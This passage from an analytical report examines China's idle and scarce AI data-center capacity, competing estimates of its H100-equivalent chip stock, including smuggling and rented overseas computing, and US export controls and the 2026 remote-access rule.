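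Skilled engineers can overcome much of this. When China Telecom's engineers tuned a cluster of Huawei chips in Guangdong, each chip ran DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model 2.5 to 4.3 times as fast as before. A local center without such engineers would have had to sell the slower service. Experts interviewed by TMTPost disagreed about whether the waste was worthwhile. Some expected a transition of three to five years, in which fast building would leave many chips unused. Others accepted the waste because they expected US restrictions to tighten and thought Chinese software would mature only if people used it.

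#### From training to running models

By 2024 many companies had given up training their own large models. TMTPost reported that only about 10% of 188 officially approved models were still in active training and that nearly half of the developers had turned to applications. ChinaTalk warns that TMTPost gave no source for this. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* also gives 10%, but for 144 companies, and cites a Chinese newspaper.

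The new demand was for inference, which was not yet enough to use the idle capacity and required a different business model. According to CAICT, centers usually rent out servers by the month for training large models but charge by the card-hour for inference. Inference customers care about memory, quick responses and reliable service, and many of the new centers had not planned for these customers.

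The glut began before DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, though AIwire and Sixth Tone both attribute much of the idle capacity to DeepSeek. TMTPost's 32% figure is from the first half of 2024, and state investment rose tenfold that year. R1 may have discouraged more companies from training their own models, but it also increased demand for inference, as companies rushed to run their own copies.

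### How the government responded

The NDRC, China's planning commission, first tried to slow construction. TMTPost reported in late 2024 that the commission had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, except possibly those using Huawei chips in a national hub. Reuters found that projects planned after 20 March 2025 faced stricter scrutiny and that local governments were barred from taking part in small ones. The NDRC also wanted builders to show a signed agreement to purchase computing power and to meet a minimum utilization rate. A person familiar with the matter did not tell Reuters the rate.

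Two sources describe a 60% target differently. The Strategist writes that every data center should reach at least 60% utilization, while Sixth Tone describes a goal of bringing 60% of the country's data centers online by the end of the year. Both probably refer to rack occupancy, for which MIIT set the same percentage in 2021. If so, the national average of 71.4% already exceeds the target, but rack occupancy doesn't measure how much the chips are used. The Strategist adds that Beijing barred new large data centers in cities where existing ones ran below 50%, whereas in 2023 MIIT had only asked for a stronger justification in such cases.

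At a high-level party meeting in 2025, President Xi Jinping criticized the rush into AI, computing power and electric vehicles, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" He also warned officials against making reckless investments and leaving the debts to others.

Some local governments changed their contracts. For a center worth about 200 million yuan, the city of Dezhou required the contractor to operate it for at least five years and to earn a minimum annual revenue from computing. These terms give the contractor a reason to look for customers before construction starts.

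#### Cheaper computing and cheaper power

Since 2023, local governments have offered computing vouchers, which lower the customer's bill rather than the builder's costs. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and one of the largest computing hubs, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, according to a newspaper feature by Lian 廉 (2026). But cities also use vouchers to compete for customers. The Strategist found that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered better terms than poorer western cities, which draws customers away from the places that have the most trouble finding them.

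Since November 2025, centers with domestic chips have been able to get electricity subsidies of up to 50%. The Strategist interprets these as further evidence of weak demand, but it also reports a simpler purpose, which is to offset the cost of the extra energy domestic chips use for the same work. The government had already restricted purchases of Nvidia's best chips.

Energy policy may also encourage new construction. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that the energy plan of June 2026 treats computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar power in the west. That could lower the cost of computing, but surplus electricity, like the earlier subsidies, is not evidence of customer demand.

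#### Monitoring and scheduling

In 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA ordered a national survey of computing facilities as they stood on 31 March. Shanghai's industry authority passed the order on to companies in the city in *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025). It asked for rack occupancy, the number of chips and the domestic share, among other things. The list does not mention card-hours, although an item on "operation" might cover them.

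The state may have more data than it publishes. In July 2026 Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, said that a live database already covered 70% of the country's computing resources. According to ITHome, the NDA can use it to see each center's operating status.

Officials also want to send work to idle chips. At a conference in June 2025, CAICT's Chen Yili described a national cloud service that would let users request an amount of computing without having to know which chips supplied it. Local versions already exist. By July 2025 Shanghai's platform offered more than 18 EFLOPS, including capacity from Karamay in Xinjiang and Changsha in central China. Wuxi's platform had connected 20 centers with about 3.6 EFLOPS but had served only 17 companies, with sales of 24 million yuan.

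These platforms trade computing by the card-hour, but an hour on a slow chip is worth less than an hour on a fast one. A program written for Nvidia chips may also fail to run on Huawei's. Scheduling can therefore help customers find suitable idle centers they don't know about, but it can't make an unsuitable center useful or create demand.

### Has the glut ended?

The largest companies face a shortage of computing capacity in late 2026. In August, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company could resell computing orders it had paid for months earlier at a profit of more than 30%. Shu (2026), in *腾讯528亿算力账*, attributes that premium to a temporary chip shortage and warns that rents could fall if many new chips arrive in 2026 and 2027. Tencent expected at the time to have enough chips by the end of the year and in 2027 to expand its cloud business, according to Zhidongxi's *豪砸514亿！马化腾：腾讯大幅增加算力采购*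 (2026).

By November Tencent's position looked worse. 21st Century Business Herald's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026) reports that Lau said both rented and self-built computing were limited and the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expected supply to remain tight for two more years. An industry expert told the newspaper that ByteDance rented 60% to 70% of its computing.

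Rising use of AI explains much of the change. China's daily consumption of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to NDA figures that CAICT cites. Even domestic chips have become scarce. *中国缺不缺算力？* (老解, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR has sold out for 2026, with orders running into 2027.

The technology commentator 老解 was replying to Xiang Ligang, a well-known industry pundit who says that China has enough computing and that chip dealers have invented the shortage. 老解 points to Tencent's capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and concludes that China may have enough computing in total but too little of the best kind. The spending alone does not prove a shortage, because buyers also paid high prices in 2023 and a glut followed.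 A delayed model is better evidence of one, since Tencent has no obvious reason to hold back its own product.

Tencent can face a shortage while chips elsewhere sit idle. Large companies that already rent much of their computing would presumably take any suitable chips on offer, so those still idle are probably too slow, too scattered or too hard to program. In April 2026 CAICT still described a mismatch between scattered supply and demand. The number of idle chips is uncertain because the 28.6% of racks not in use in June 2026 may hold no chips, and TMTPost's count of card-hours is more than two years old.

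## What do the figures show about export controls and compute governance?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. To judge how well the restrictions work, analysts need to know how much computing power China has and where it came from. The official Chinese total is of limited use because it does not separate imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

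Two ChinaTalk analysts tried to fill this gap in 2026. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chips. In a second estimate, published a day later under the same title, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the AI services that China runs. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e). They compared results only after finishing, and Zakaria took the agreement as a sign that their estimates might be roughly right.

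### Counting the chips

Zakaria's count has four parts:

| Origin of the computing | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

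The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The four estimates are unlikely to all be far too high or all be far too low, so a true 90% range would be narrower if the four ranges are right.

The estimate is most reliable for legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings give an idea of their sales to China. The largest item is 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e because of their low peak speed. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power. For Chinese chips, Zakaria had to rely on advertised speeds, which he doubts they always reach. He also did not subtract chips that have burned out.

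Remote access is the largest and least certain part. Zakaria simulated the likely size of known projects, especially a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the US firm Oracle, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none told him.

He also doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of network delay. A reader commented that delay hardly matters for training and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about delay, because during training most of the data moves between chips inside the data center, and the developer in China mainly sends instructions and receives results.

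### How much came from smugglers?

For 2024, Zakaria adopted an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025, he ran a simulation that drew each uncertain quantity at random 200,000 times, and the median result was 312,000 H100e. His earlier median was 240,000, but he raised it by 30% in response to news of an alleged scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro to send about $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

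Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research organization that tracks AI computing, has a higher median of 660,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch approached the quantity from two sides:

- **Diversion:** Epoch collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or left legal supply chains. It scaled this up for undetected cases and down for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The median was about 530,000.
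- **Resale:** Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's gray market by the likely volume per seller, and allowed for sales that bypass the market. The median was about 700,000.

The two estimates overlap, but each depends on a weakly supported guess. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, a rate based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversion cases.

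Epoch's median is 47% above ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents but 23% above in number of chips. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's view that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Customs records offer some independent support for large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

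### Does the official total agree?

China reported 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e. The comparable part of Zakaria's count leaves out chips abroad:

| Chips inside China, around the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips (ChinaTalk) | 1.4 |
| Official total | 1.6 |
| All three domestic parts of ChinaTalk's count | 1.8 |
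| The same, with Epoch's smuggling estimate | 2.0 |

ChinaTalk rates chips by their 8-bit speed, while the Chinese government uses their 16-bit speed. This makes little difference, because most of these chips, including the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The official total comes from Chinese agencies and Zakaria's count mainly from sales data, so their closeness makes it unlikely that the official total is several times too high. It also supports the usual conversion to H100s. If China had added up the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations with many zeros, 1,590 EFLOPS would equal only 0.8 million H100e, far less than the legal and Chinese-made chips alone.

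But the match isn't enough to determine how many chips smugglers brought in, because the official total lies between the counts with and without smuggled chips. It also doesn't test the remote-access estimate or show how many of the chips are in use.

The growth in 2026 is harder to explain. By the end of September the official total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, an increase of about 1.0 million H100e in nine months, which is more than all the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* forecast 300,000 to 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips in 2026, worth at most 460,000 H100e at Zakaria's conversion rate. The rest may have come from newer Huawei chips, other Chinese makers and smuggling, or it may reflect more complete counting. The independent estimates stop at about the end of 2025, so they don't yet show which explanation is right.

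### Working backwards from demand

Corvino's estimate depends even more on how many chips are idle. He first estimated that inference for China's chatbots, business software, video generators, surveillance systems and other services uses 237,000 H100e around the clock. Business customers account for the largest share, about 50,000 H100e, while about 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000.

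He then took four steps:

1. He assumed that chips deployed for inference are busy 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity. Dividing 237,000 by 55% gives 431,000 H100e.
2. He estimated that Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, this requires 128,000 H100e.
3. Adding the two gives about 558,000 H100e, which he calls the minimum installed base.
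4. He divided this by 20%, his estimate of the share of all China's chips that are "doing anything at a given moment", and arrived at 2.8 million.

The last step adjusts for idle chips a second time, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs. By Corvino's own definition, he should have divided only the chips running at a given moment. There are 271,000 of these, 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year).

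| Share of all chips running | Corvino's method (558,000 ÷ share) | Running chips only (271,000 ÷ share) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The correction lowers the central estimate to half of Zakaria's count. The original calculation would hold if the 20% meant the share of chips that owners have put into service. But then four-fifths of the chips would be in transit, in reserve or still starting up, and fewer than 10% of all chips would be running at any time, which is below Corvino's own range of 10% to 30%.

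The 20% figure also has a weak basis. Corvino took it from conversations and from the range that others commonly propose. The published reports of such low use mainly concern centers backed by local governments. They provide little information about Alibaba's own data centers, and even less about chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates therefore adds little support to the figure of 2.8 million. Citing the demand estimate as evidence that most Chinese chips are idle would also be circular, because Corvino assumed that they were.

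Corvino's growth scenarios have a similar problem. He calculated that China would need about 11 million H100e if demand for inference rose fivefold, but he assumed that 80% of the larger fleet would still be out of service. A company short of computing would use its idle chips first, and by his figures about 2.3 million H100e in service would be enough. Rapid growth in demand could therefore have turned a glut into a shortage within a year or two, without any fall in supply.

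### How China compares with the United States

Zakaria compared his figures with Epoch AI's estimate that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) worldwide. His 2.8 million would be 14% of that, and the 1.8 million inside China would be 9%. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

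These shares describe ownership. Some of the chips American companies own are outside the United States, and some serve Chinese customers, so the same chip can count as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes smuggled chips and rented foreign computing from its totals for China. Epoch considers smuggling unlikely to close much of the gap, which is millions of chips. Even if its highest smuggling estimate were right, the five American companies would still own several times as much as China has at home.

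### Do the controls matter if China has so many chips?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued on a podcast earlier that year that China already had enough computing to build leading AI models. He said training divides the work among many chips, so "why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together" when energy is cheap? Nvidia stood to gain from looser export controls, but China does have abundant electricity, a large chip industry and a fast-growing stock of AI chips.

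Huang also cited China's 60% share of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk responds that this probably refers to chips for cars and household appliances, which can't train an AI model. More importantly, it notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip reads from memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Replacing one fast chip with several slow ones also means sending more data between chips, so beyond some point adding chips hardly speeds up training.

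ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each have computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips (2 million H100e). One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most advanced in a few tightly connected clusters. The other has 7 million mostly weak chips and can't train the next generation of models. China is closer to the second. Zakaria's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China corresponds to about 4.8 million physical chips, which on average run at less than 40% of an H100's speed.

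Huang's argument is stronger for inference, because weak chips can each run a small model for different customers with little communication between them. ChinaTalk accepts that total computing power matters for spreading AI through an economy. So the controls probably restrict China's ability to train the most advanced models more than its ability to offer AI services widely.

#### What idle centers say about the controls

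In 2024 and early 2025, many owners of Chinese AI centers could not find customers, yet smuggled Nvidia chips were expensive. Epoch AI estimates that they could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not have paid so much if the idle chips had suited their needs. The empty centers therefore give only some support to the simplest argument against export controls, which is that a shortage of chips is not what holds back Chinese AI.

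By late 2026 even Tencent was short of computing power. US export controls were not necessarily the cause, because demand for AI computing had grown enormously and the Chinese government was also restricting imports.

Both the US and Chinese governments have restricted sales of the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department replaced its presumed refusal of export licenses for this chip and others of similar speed with case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters. But Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about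 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

The Chinese government, rather than the American one, was the immediate obstacle to importing those 600,000 chips, which equal nearly a quarter of China's official capacity in September. Critics of the controls can argue that a government desperate for computing would have let them in, but the companies that need the chips don't make the decision, and Beijing may accept a shortage now to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers. Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify for the relaxed US policy.

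Small deliveries can still matter. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026. Ten thousand H200s are only 0.4% of the national total, but they are enough to train a large model if they are in one well-connected cluster.

### Who holds the chips, and who uses them?

Compute governance is the idea that governments can monitor or limit AI development through chips and data centers. Its supporters need to know who controls large clusters, but China's published totals do not show this. Even the official count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each does not show who owns them or which chips they use.

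John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, suggested in a letter to the Commerce Department limiting China's total AI computing to 10% of US capacity. Whether China exceeds that limit depends on what counts as capacity. If US capacity means the roughly 14 million H100e that the five large companies own, the limit is 1.4 million. At the end of 2025, China was about at that limit counting only legal and Chinese-made chips, somewhat above it by the official total, and at twice the limit including smuggled chips and remote access.

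According to ChinaTalk, Moolenaar's later SCALE Act would allow exports of chips up to 110% as fast as the best that China can make in quantity. Officials would then have to assess a few Chinese chips instead of the country's whole stock.

#### The new rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one abroad. To address this, ChinaTalk called for legislation such as the Remote Access Security Act and for a "Know Your Customer" rule that would make cloud providers identify their clients. The Biden administration had proposed the rule in January 2024.

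The Commerce Department's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centers must check who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires a license for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

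The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. Linked data centers count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a cluster. Centers that already provide more than the threshold to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license.

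The rule could reduce the largest uncertainty in Zakaria's count, because the US government will learn from license applications who rents large amounts of computing. The public may not see that information. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users. The chips that run these systems can often train other models, so officials will need to know what a cluster is used for as well as who rents it. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes Moolenaar's praise for the rule, but the rule will do little about smaller rentals or chips already smuggled into China.

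Two bills in Congress would give the US government more information. The Cloud Security Act, which Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider that profits from a suspicious customer could choose not to report it. The China AI Power Report Act, a Senate bill described in Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), would require the US government to assess China's chips, data centers and computing capacity every year for three years. The government would have to submit an unclassified report but could put the most sensitive findings in a classified annex.
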